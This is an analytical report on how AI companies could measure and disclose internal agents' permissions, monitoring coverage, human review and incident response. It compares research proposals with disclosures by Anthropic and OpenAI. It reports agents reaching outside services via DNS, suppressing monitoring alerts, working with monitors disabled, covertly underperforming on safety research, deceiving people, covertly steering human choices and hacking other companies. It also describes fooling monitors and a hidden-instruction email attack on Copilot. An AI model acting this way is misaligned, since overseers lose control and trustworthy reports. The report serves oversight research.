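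Usage figures are most informative when reported alongside figures on permissions. If 20 agents have permission to edit the training code and only six did so in the past three months, the company can probably withdraw the other 14 agents' permission with little disruption. If logs show an edit by an agent outside those 20, the access controls have failed, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. Logs miss any activity the company doesn't record, and they are unreliable where an agent can alter them.

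Pistillo and colleagues consider agents' permission to use computing power especially important to measure, because computing power limits how fast AI research can go. In their comparison, an agent that speeds up code on AI chips makes only operational decisions, while an automated researcher that designs new models could, with enough computing power, influence how a successor is trained and evaluated.

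One measure is the computing time that agents can commit to experiments without human approval. A limit on each agent doesn't show how much they can use together. If 1,000 agents may each use 100 chip-hours a day, their combined limit is 100,000. Pistillo and colleagues allow for this by counting what agents can use "alone or in groups able to coordinate".

They don't specify what the percentage is of, which matters because an allowance of 1% of a million chips is 10,000 chips, twice as many as 50% of a 10,000-chip cluster. A regulator would need both the share, which shows how much of its research a company has assigned to agents, and the absolute amount, which is the better guide to what those agents could build.

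Other proposals measure computing differently. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing the computing used for experiments that people designed and coded with the computing used for experiments by AI models. Charnock and colleagues would have companies report what share of internal inference (the computing used to run models) goes to internally deployed models. These figures measure how much work AI does, but a person might have approved every job. Discretionary computing comes closer to measuring access, provided that companies agree on what counts as approval. If a researcher approves a month's computing budget and leaves an agent to choose the experiments, the whole budget should count as discretionary, because the agent still decides what to run.

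### Checks by people

The share of changes that human experts review is the simplest of the human-check measures. If a company makes 1,000 changes to its training pipeline in a month and experts review 400 of them, the share is 40%. Charnock and colleagues chose this measure because an undetected error or act of sabotage in AI-written work could spread to later models, and because they think reporting the scale and method of review would burden companies very little.

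They ask for the method of review because the percentage doesn't measure its quality. As Chan and colleagues point out, "human review" may mean a quick glance or a detailed audit. A change counts as reviewed whether an expert reads every line or accepts an AI-written summary. A high percentage can also hide important gaps, since a company that reviews 98% of its changes might leave out the 2% that affect its monitors.

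Delaney and colleagues propose a similar measure, how much model-generated code enters production systems without human review. Subtracting the reviewed share of all changes from 100% doesn't give this figure, which covers only agent-written changes. Suppose agents wrote 900 of 1,000 changes and people wrote 100, and experts reviewed all the human-written changes and 300 of the agents' changes. Experts then reviewed 40% of all changes, but 600 of the 900 agent-written changes, or 67%, went in without review. The second figure better describes agents' freedom, but a company can calculate it only if it knows who wrote each change. Chan and colleagues warn that many outputs are partly human and partly AI work, and that companies may need to build systems to label them.

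A third possible denominator is all agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from companies' own reports that people review less than 0.01% of it. The figure is alarming, but it will shrink almost regardless of how careful a company is. They cite an OpenAI mathematics project in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They estimate that one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish.

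If agents produce ten times as much text and reviewers read the same amount, the share of text reviewed falls by 90%, even if people still check every change to the training code. The share of pipeline changes that people review is more useful because it covers only work that could alter the next model.

Prior approval can be measured as the share of privileged actions that a person approved before they took effect, whereas review can happen afterward. A company can inflate this share with broad approvals. If an engineer clicks "allow" at the start of a task and the agent then makes 200 changes, the company might count all 200 as approved. A stricter rule would count only actions whose content the engineer saw before approving them.

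Even then, the engineer may just agree with the agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents covertly favoured one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. To test for this, they suggest planting flawed proposals among the agents' proposals for important decisions and measuring how many of the flawed ones people override. If managers reject 12 of 20 planted proposals, the override rate is 60%. A manager who rejects almost everything would also score well, so the company should also report how often managers reject sound proposals.

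Chan and colleagues would use surveys for similar decisions, such as launching a training run. Staff would report whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Surveys take less effort than planting proposals but are less reliable, because staff may have reason to understate their reliance on AI.

None of these measures shows whether the reviewer understood the work. Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so approval without understanding would not qualify. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly criticizes the metrics that companies have reported because none of them addresses staff understanding. This gap matters more as agents' work gets harder to follow, since a company could keep its review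 share at 100% while its reviewers understood less and less.

### Failures and planted flaws

Counts of failures show whether the limits on agents work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record each incident in which an AI system tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation. The record would include how the company detected the incident, how severe it was and whether the behaviour seemed goal-directed. Pistillo and colleagues want a description of any case where an agent made a decision the company had reserved for people. Delaney and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold and include any attempted unauthorised action or unexplained behaviour that deserves investigation.

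These definitions would produce very different totals. An agent that tries to start a forbidden training run and fails would appear in the first and third counts but not in the second. An agent that starts one because it misread its instructions might appear only in the second and third.

A bigger problem is that a company can report only the incidents it notices. If it doubles its monitoring, its count may rise even though its agents behave as before. A company that barely monitors its agents could report no incidents.

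Planted flaws offer a partial solution. A tester inserts problems, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, into agents' work and counts how many go undetected. Pistillo and colleagues call these "seeded flaws" and define the miss rate as the share that neither monitors nor human reviewers catch.

Small gaps at each stage add up. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws. Its monitors cover 90% of agent activity and flag 90% of the flaws in what they cover, and reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged flaws. If nobody reads unflagged work, the company catches about 730 flaws (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and misses about 270. If reviewers also have time for only half the flags, it misses about 640. A company that reported only its monitors' 90% detection rate would make its defences look much better than they are.

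American regulators already require similar tests elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples:

- **Airport screening.** The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them.
- **Clinical laboratories.** Laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples, or face sanctions.

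Both tests cover people doing their normal work, an area where AI companies have the least evidence. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent sessions to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

Planting flaws in code is riskier than projecting a weapon onto a screen, because a backdoor that everyone misses could end up in a real model. The tester has to track every planted flaw and remove any that go undetected before they take effect. Chan and colleagues avoid this danger in their version, "oversight red-teaming", by running the test in a sealed copy of the research environment. A model instructed to cause harm tries to get past the company's oversight systems, and the company reports the percentage of attempts it detects. Chan and colleagues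 accept that the copy may be less realistic.

Neither version is likely to measure real performance exactly. Pistillo and colleagues expect planted-flaw tests to overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than those a capable agent would devise. A company that chose which flaws to plant would have a reason to choose easy ones.

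Companies should also report false alarms, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for AI monitors. A monitor that flagged every session would catch all the harmful ones but give reviewers far too many to check. If 100 of a million agent sessions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions will produce about 1,090 flags, of which only about 8% are real. Reviewers who dismiss about 11 false flags for every real one may become careless.

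Readers can use a miss rate to estimate the total number of incidents from the number reported. If a company reports 12 incidents and its tests with planted flaws suggest that it misses 40% of incidents, the likely total is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. This estimate is rough because it depends on the planted flaws resembling real incidents, but it is more informative than the reported count alone.

Chan and colleagues also propose that companies take a random sample of agents' finished outputs, such as code changes, and report the share with defects at each level of human review, along with how long the defects took to find. If unreviewed changes had many more defects than reviewed ones, the company would have good reason to expand review. A higher defect rate among reviewed changes would be harder to interpret, because companies probably send their most difficult changes to reviewers. Some defects surface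 long after the work is finished, so the latest figures will tend to understate the defect rate.

### From action to fix

Detection is of limited use if nobody acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose adding together three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix.

For example, in September 2026 an agent at OpenAI used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run "2.5 hours later".

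If the 2.5 hours began with the review, the total was at most 15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes. If they began with the agent's action, the total was 150 minutes. In either case, the final stage took about nine-tenths of the time. A company that published only its time to flag or its time to review would have reported 15 minutes or three minutes, even though the agent's run continued for more than two hours.

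After a company stops an agent's run, other agents could still use the same route until someone closes it. A reporting standard would therefore have to say whether the measured time ends when the company contains the incident or when it repairs the weakness. Reporting both times would be better.

A delay of two and a half hours is much more worrying for an agent that can change the training code than for one in a sealed test cluster. Companies should therefore break these delays down by the systems an agent could reach.

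The average time to handle a flag can hide a backlog because it leaves out flags that are still waiting. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff normally review about 50 a week. At that pace, clearing the queue would take 100 weeks, though the company could presumably speed up in an emergency. After the first week, the company might report that it had handled 50 flags within a few days each, even though 4,950 were still waiting. Reports should therefore include the number of open flags and the age of the oldest alongside the average. Pistillo and colleagues would treat a lengthening delay during a surge of flags as a warning to governments that human review is under strain.

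A company could also shorten its time to fix flags by letting agents resolve them. That might be sensible when an agent can stop a dangerous job in seconds, but it would also give agents more of the review. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report these cases separately, including their share of all flags and their time to fix.

Time measures leave out incidents that nobody detects. A company with poor monitors could report short times because it catches only the obvious cases, so the miss rate and the time to fix need to appear together.

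### Can companies' figures be compared?

Critics could object that most of these numbers mean different things at different companies, and the proposals themselves support this objection. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent definitions of defects and human review could make their figures hard to compare, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company currently discloses information using its own metrics.

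Differences in how companies organise their systems could make their access figures misleading. Suppose company A keeps all its code in one shared repository, and 600 of its 1,000 agents can propose edits anywhere in it. Company B stores its training code separately, and only 20 of its 1,000 agents can edit it. If each company reports the share of its agents with edit permission, A reports 60% and B reports 2%, so A looks 30 times as exposed. But A's system blocks any change to the training code until a person approves it, while B's 20 agents can approve their own changes and so alter the next model without anyone checking.

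A common inventory of systems would fix much of this. It would identify systems by what they do, such as training models, storing weights or monitoring agents, regardless of their name or location. It would also define which permission to count. If both companies counted agents able to change the live training code without human approval, A would report zero and B would report 20.

The proposals contain parts of such an inventory. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that CAISSI, the body proposed to set the federal standard, could develop a common list of consequential decisions, including weakening the oversight of agents. Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators or industry groups to produce standard reporting templates. Charnock and colleagues expect each company to need an inventory of its internal models, and think most of the cost of reporting would come from setting this up. They also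 caution against overly prescriptive guidelines. An inventory of models would not be enough for access reporting, because it would leave out the systems those models can reach.

A shared inventory would do more to standardize the numerators of these measures than the denominators. One company may count an agent and its 50 helpers as one agent, while another counts 51. Using agent-hours would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a faster model does more in an hour. A shared inventory also would not make one company's human review as thorough as another's. Planted-flaw tests would need flaws of similar difficulty across companies, and a shared set could lose its value if the flaws leaked into models' training data.

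The objection is therefore strong against ranking companies by their percentages, but much weaker against yes-or-no answers, such as whether any agent can approve its own change to a monitor, and against durations with an agreed start and end. Most of the ratios are better suited to tracking one company over time, which requires the company to keep its definitions fixed or recalculate its earlier figures whenever it changes them.

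## What have developers disclosed so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much work their internal agents do and how often their monitors flag it. They have published far less about what those agents have permission to change. Google and Meta took part in METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026, but METR mostly reported its findings for the group as a whole.

### Anthropic's September figures

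On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released measurements that it plans to update regularly. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as a way to communicate the pace of AI development.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company estimated that its Claude model "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4 on the automation scale, where AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large parts of it under close direction. None of the measured work reached AL5, full autonomy.

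Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A single percentage also doesn't show how the work is distributed. If AI led 26% of the work across 100 equally large lines of research, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in each, or every task in 26 of them and none in the rest. Pistillo and colleagues worry about the second case, because AI could then be improving AI with little human involvement while the company's average stayed low. They want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

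Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes these figures as conservative, because Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures show what the computing power was used for, but not how much of it agents could commit without approval.

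Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to describing access. One monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month and nearly 700 a day. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, that would be about one block for every 1,000 agent-hours. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic said how many blocks were false alarms and which systems the agents were trying to reach. A falling rate could mean either that agents were behaving better or that the monitor had become more lenient.

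A second monitor reviews transcripts, the records of agents' activity, after the fact. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to human reviewers.

### How complete is the monitoring?

Mint reports that 100% of agents' actions pass through the first monitor. Pistillo and colleagues point out that this claim covers only the most-used internal platform. A month earlier, Anthropic's own Risk Report had described less complete coverage. The company's monitoring did not reach all agent use and read only a sample of some kinds of traffic, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

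The two accounts are compatible, because the September claim concerns one platform and the monitor that checks actions in advance. Anthropic had also expanded its monitoring in the meantime. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company's after-the-fact monitoring now covered "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. The remaining uses are unknown and could involve agents with unusual permissions.

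Coverage figures also depend on a company knowing about all its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. Until April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on conversations on its human feedback platforms, and that traffic never reached any review system. These were people's chats rather than agents' work, but a monitoring percentage calculated at the time could easily have omitted them from both the numerator and the denominator.

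In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed how much Anthropic disclosed in its August report without being obliged to, provided the company was not silently omitting the worst of it. Outsiders cannot tell from the public version whether it was omitting anything of that kind.

### How much of the agents' work do people read?

Anthropic's figures allow a more exact calculation for its own agents than Pistillo and colleagues' headline estimate of less than 0.01%. The company has not published its total number of transcripts, but Business Today gives the rate at which the second monitor flags them, one to two per thousand. If 100,000 flags a week represent that share, the weekly total is between:

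- 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts, and
- 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts.

People read about 50 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts, a human review rate of 0.00005% to 0.0001%, or one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same result in a footnote. Their headline figure is 100 to 200 times higher because they chose a cautious upper limit that also covers OpenAI.

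The calculation assumes that the flag count and the flag rate describe the same monitor over the same period, and that people read only the 50 escalated cases. It also assumes that the rate is a share of all transcripts on the platform. If the monitor covers only a sample, the true total is larger and people read an even smaller share. Rounding matters much less, since 60 cases read and 90,000 flags would raise the upper end only to about 0.00013%.

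A bigger uncertainty is what Anthropic counts as a transcript. Running 30,000 agents around the clock would produce about 5 million agent-hours a week, so 50 to 100 million transcripts would cover an average of only three to six minutes each. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, or two to five per transcript. An agent that works on an experiment for hours makes far more decisions than that. Anthropic may be counting many brief sessions by helper agents or splitting long sessions into pieces, or the flags may cover more than the 30,000 agents. If reviewers read whole sessions but the total counts pieces, the calculation understates how much they read, perhaps by a large factor.

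About 50 in 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Automated review handles the rest. This could be reasonable if the automated stages reliably rank the worst cases highest, but Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps, as Pistillo and colleagues quote from the August report. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether 50 cases a week is enough.

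Both rates count only reviews by people who check agents for safety, not ordinary code review, in which engineers check a change before it is added to the company's shared code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that people still examine more than a tiny share of the work. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of "internal AI agent activity", but later in the paper they refer to "dedicated human safety review". The evidence supports only the narrower description.

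Suppose 1,000 engineers each reviewed ten agent-written changes a week. They would do 10,000 reviews, 200 times as many as the safety reviewers. Even if each review counted as reading a whole transcript, people would still read only 0.01% to 0.02% of what the agents produce. This percentage is therefore a poor measure of oversight. The share of training-code changes that people review would be more useful, but Anthropic's September figures do not include it.

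Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues cite this as evidence that the volume of AI work pushes reviewers towards approving it without real scrutiny.

The calculation also leaves out people directing their own agents. Anthropic found that people intervened an average of 5.4 times per internal session with Claude Code, its coding agent, in August 2025, and still intervened 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it may have needed less correction, though staff may also have been paying less attention. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

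The weekly figures also omit investigations. After finding a fourth cybersecurity incident involving its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other sources for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. This search can't be added to the weekly figures because it covered different transcripts and a model did the second stage of the review. But it shows that a company can generate hundreds of millions of transcripts in places that a count of agents on its main platform may not include.

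### OpenAI

OpenAI compares the amount of work done by agents with the amount done by people. In November 2026 its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Agents contributed about 85% of the combined workdays (5.7 ÷ 6.7). The ratio is weak evidence of how much control people have over the agents, since one researcher might closely direct six agents while another lets six choose their own experiments. OpenAI also publishes agents' success rates for different kinds of research task, but not automation levels like Anthropic's.

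OpenAI's most relevant disclosure on oversight is *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, from March 2026. Pistillo and colleagues infer from it that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of internal coding agents went to a person for review. That is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's rate. However, the two companies may divide agents' work into records of very different lengths, and OpenAI's figure covers only coding agents, so the higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's oversight is better.

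OpenAI has said that it monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, so the unmonitored share is again unknown. Its monitor reads a full conversation within about 30 minutes of the conversation ending. If the monitor raises a flag, staff should either quickly dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. In the September chatbot incident, the run continued after the flag for more than four times the 30-minute target.

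Anthropic's published times are harder to compare. The company reported that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, or within a few days during a model's early deployment. Pistillo and colleagues want the company to also report how long staff take to resolve problems.

OpenAI now reports individual failures more regularly. According to Soni, it said in September 2026 that it would begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour, and it released six. Later reports described covert underperformance on safety research and agents that suppressed monitoring alerts or started work with monitoring disabled.

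These reports are some of the best public evidence about the access agents actually have. If an agent disabled a monitor, it had the access to do so, regardless of its listed permissions. But a report on one agent doesn't show how many others could have done the same. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many agents could change its monitors before and after it fixed the problem.

### Google, Meta and METR's findings

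Pistillo and colleagues cite no comparable figures from Google or Meta on the number of agents, their permissions or human review of their work, though either company may have published some elsewhere. They cite a June 2026 roadmap for controlling AI agents from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as evidence that AI monitors do most of the reviewing. They also cite a BBC report that Meta said its AI had hacked another company, and a Reuters report, based on the Wall Street Journal, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These reports show that agents got past some limit, but not how many agents had similar access.

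METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what its May 2026 assessment found about oversight at all four companies. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic did this with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find it very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's planning.

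The findings about agents' conduct make it more important to know what permissions they have. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company actively investigating it. These conclusions apply to February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

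80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the most useful account of agents' permissions. An agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, so some agents at AI companies can probably do whatever a research scientist there can do. 80,000 Hours describes this kind of access as common across technology companies but acknowledges that AI companies may be stricter than most.

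Under this practice, the number of agents with sensitive access can grow without anyone granting a new permission. If 200 employees can edit the training code and each runs two agents, 400 agents may be able to edit it. If each employee starts running ten, the number rises to 2,000. A company that reports only how many employees have access would report 200 in both cases.

Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, so an agent using one employee's permissions could not obtain the weights without persuading someone else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but as of May 2026 it was unclear whether the company had introduced it. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta.

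METR's summary gives no numbers for agents' permissions at any of the four companies. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so even a fuller account might not have let readers rank them.

### Why companies report work more than permissions

The table compares these disclosures with measures that researchers have proposed or ordinary security practice suggests. "Absent" means that neither Pistillo and colleagues nor the press coverage of Anthropic's September figures gives a figure for that measure. Anthropic's August Risk Report, which is about 186 pages and partly redacted, may contain more. For Google and Meta, "none cited" means only that METR's summary and Pistillo and colleagues give no figure.

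| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of agents** | Published for one platform | Partly: agent workdays per human workday | None cited | None cited |
| **Research work done by AI** | Published | Partly: success rates by type of task | None cited | None cited |
| **Monitoring coverage** | Partly: complete for one platform | Partly: "most" settings | None cited | None cited |
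| **Safety review by people** | Partly: weekly cases, but no total | Partly: an implied range | None cited | None cited |
| **Write access** | Absent | Absent | None cited | None cited |
| **Standing access** | Absent | Absent | None cited | None cited |
| **Privileged actions** | Absent: the total covers all actions | Absent | None cited | None cited |
| **Discretionary computing** | Absent | Absent | None cited | None cited |
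| **Reviewed changes** | Absent | Absent | None cited | None cited |
| **Prior approval** | Partly: two-person rule for weights | Partly: two-person rule for weights | Partly: rule planned for weights | None cited |
| **Overridden proposals** | Partly: one trial | Absent | None cited | None cited |
| **Limits bypassed** | Partly: selected incidents | Partly: regular incident reports | None cited, apart from a press report | Partly: one incident |
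| **Defects** | Absent | Absent | None cited | None cited |
| **Flaws missed** | Partly: tests of monitors only | Partly: tests of monitors only | None cited | None cited |
| **Time to fix** | Partly: time to review | Partly: individual incidents | None cited | None cited |

In the trial in the Anthropic column, people usually chose the option that their AI agent covertly favoured. The trial tested human judgement, but Anthropic has not published an override rate for its own managers' decisions. The company told investors in November 2026 that it was considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but did not say which ones.

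The gap exists partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were describing how quickly AI is taking over research, so they measured how much work agents do. A list of permissions would instead show exposure. An agent with access to every monitor might do almost no work and so barely affect the 26%.

Data on agents' work is also easier to collect than data on their access. Companies already keep finished code, staff messages and computing bills for other purposes, and can count them. Permissions are spread across many systems, and agents that work through employees' logins are hard even to count.

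Commercial incentives probably matter too, though neither company has given them as a reason. Reporting that AI leads a high share of research suggests to customers and investors that the product works, while reporting that a high share of agents can edit training code has no marketing value and would raise awkward questions. Current laws don't require the second figure, so a company that published it would take a risk that its competitors could avoid.

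Security is the strongest reason for withholding details. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had redacted text that could increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. A list of which agents can reach which systems could help an intruder choose a target. Even so, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included sections on the monitoring of code changes and the security of model weights, along with a fully redacted appendix. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a simple count, such as the number of agents that can change a monitor without approval, because an intruder would learn very little from it about how to gain that access.

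## Who should receive the figures, and how can secrets be protected?

How much secrecy is justified depends on how detailed the report is and who reads it. A company can show its board everything without informing any outsider, but any figure it publishes for voters is also available to rivals, hackers and AI models.

### What each recipient could do

The board of directors could act fastest. If directors learned that agents could approve their own changes to the training code, they could order managers to remove that power the same day. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety warnings with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But a board depends on managers for its figures, and directors face the same competitive pressure that leads managers to widen agents' access. If a board knew of a problem and did nothing, outsiders might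 never find out.

Third-party assessors have technical skill that directors and many officials lack. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. Figures on permissions would help assessors like him decide which agents to examine first. But assessors can only recommend changes, and they usually need the company's invitation. They also often sign a non-disclosure agreement, so an assessor who finds something alarming may have nobody to tell. SB 53 bars contracts that stop a developer's risk staff from warning the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The law defines those staff as employees, so its protection probably doesn't cover outside assessors.

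A state or EU regulator can compare companies, which a single company's board cannot do, and can ask why one company's agents have far more access than another's. It may also have the power to fine them. Delaney and colleagues warn that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive, and a small state office could file the reports without assessing them. A regulator would also hold several companies' reports in one place, making it a good target for spies.

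A federal national-security body would probably be better at guarding such reports. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to give AI companies intelligence support and to see more of their internal systems, and access figures could help with both. If an intelligence agency knew that foreign hackers were targeting coding agents, it could use the figures to warn the companies whose coding agents can reach model weights. But the figures might end up in classified files that state regulators and most legislators never see. A government that regards AI as a strategic race might also use them to press a slower company to automate more.

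The public cannot order a company to do anything, but it includes people who would not be on any official list of recipients. Independent researchers could spot inconsistencies, customers could ask questions before signing contracts, and a company's own engineers could compare the published figures with what they see at work. But public readers are the most likely to misread a percentage, and a company cannot take back a figure after publishing it.

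### The case for secrecy

Intruders usually have to learn how a network is laid out before they can do much damage, and a permission list would save them that work. Agents make such a list more useful to attackers, who may be able to misuse an agent's access without breaking in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot send private data to an outside server. If an AI company had an agent that read bug reports from the public and could also edit the monitors, anyone who knew this would know to plant hidden instructions in a bug report.

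This is a good reason to keep the list from the public. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Companies rarely publish the results. But the same reason doesn't justify keeping the list from everyone. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the software that screens for harmful use. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

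A misaligned model is a harder case because it is already inside the company and may hold some of the permissions on the list. It would benefit most from knowing which activity is unmonitored and how long a flag waits before a person reads it. Published text can also end up in the training data of later models, including those of other companies. Delaney and colleagues think developers should consider this when deciding what to redact, although they think the information that reaches AI systems is generally easier to control.

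That control requires more than keeping a report confidential, because a company might well ask an agent to compile the figures, and the draft would then be stored on systems that other agents can search. Still, an agent would learn little from a simple count of permissions that it couldn't learn by trying its own permissions. The concern is much stronger for gaps in monitoring and for review times, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some information about both.

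Access figures could also reveal a company's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues worry that details of computing use could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that details of how models are used could expose proprietary methods. If a company gave 500 more agents write access to the code that generates practice problems, for example, its rivals could guess which line of research is going well.

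Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries, delay sensitive details, or normalise figures so that readers see a trend without the underlying amounts. Delay works well for research plans, which go out of date, but less well against attackers, since a permission may last for years. Companies also weaken their argument for secrecy when they volunteer similar information. Anthropic, for instance, has said that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive on average.

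Redaction is least useful against the worry that disclosure will spur rivals to automate faster, because the headline figure alone could spur them. If one company reported that agents' share of discretionary computing had risen from 10% to 60% in a quarter, a competitor's managers might decide that having people approve each experiment was too slow. Charnock and colleagues would move figures that could worsen such a race into confidential reports. They consider the overall risk minimal because regulators and assessors would oversee companies better with more information. That is optimistic, since it assumes they will use the information well.

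Publication could also lower standards even without a race. Charnock and colleagues describe a "marginal risk" argument, in which a company excuses its own practices by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones. They also expect some companies to improve in order to look like the best in the industry. They don't estimate which effect would be larger.

Finally, a company may stop measuring whatever it would have to disclose. SB 53, for example, requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a company that assesses less has less to summarise. The company must still follow the assessment process in its published framework, but it wrote that framework itself. It would probably keep counting permissions, since its security team needs access-control records anyway. It could much more easily drop planted-flaw tests, which cost money and could produce embarrassing results.

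As a partial remedy, Delaney and colleagues want a company that omits a listed type of evidence to explain why, since otherwise a reader can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. With a fixed list of measures, a company that stopped testing its reviewers would have to leave a visible blank. Charnock and colleagues would instead reduce the motive to stop testing by letting third parties keep their reviews confidential, so that companies have less to fear from a bad result. The two remedies can work together, although confidentiality wouldn't reassure a company that fears its regulator more than the press.

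### Dividing the report into layers

Both groups of researchers would vary the amount of detail by reader. Charnock and colleagues propose a high-level public report, redacted where needed, and a fuller one for regulators or trusted third parties. Delaney and colleagues propose a public summary and a report to the regulator that is as complete as reasonably possible. They would put details about insider threats, such as staff vetting and the rules for granting access, in a separate confidential annex because a malicious employee could exploit this information.

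Charnock and colleagues would let companies decide which information to keep private until the risks are clearer, but Delaney and colleagues write that a company should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with the appropriate legal authority solely because it is confidential. The second position is stronger, because a company has a reason to claim that anything embarrassing is dangerous to disclose.

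Charnock and colleagues want companies to report the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. They suggest that a more detailed version, which counts the defects found, might belong in private summaries because it could reveal gaps in oversight and raise safety concerns. That is a fair reason if an attacker could use the gap, but outsiders have a good claim to know if it only shows that too few people are checking the work.

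Separating the annex from the public summary is also difficult in practice when agents work through employees' logins, because information about AI misbehaviour then overlaps heavily with information about employees' access. Delaney and colleagues treat the first kind as more suitable for a public summary, but a table of which agents can edit the training code would also show which teams' employees can edit it. Companies whose agents work this way should put the detailed list of agents' permissions in the confidential annex and only totals in the summary.

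Neither proposal provides for records that outsiders may view only on company premises. This arrangement would suit material too sensitive to send even to a regulator, such as agents' identities and logs of their actions. The nearest published model is in the RUSI paper, which recommends "no-export environments", where an assessor can work with sensitive material but can't copy it out.

### One figure in three versions

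The divisions below illustrate how the layers might work at the example company, where 20 of the 1,000 agents can change the company's training code.

| | Public summary | Confidential report | Viewed on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents with write access** | 2%, rounded to a whole percentage | 20 agents: 15 with standing access and five with access for one task | The identity of each agent and the employee responsible for it |
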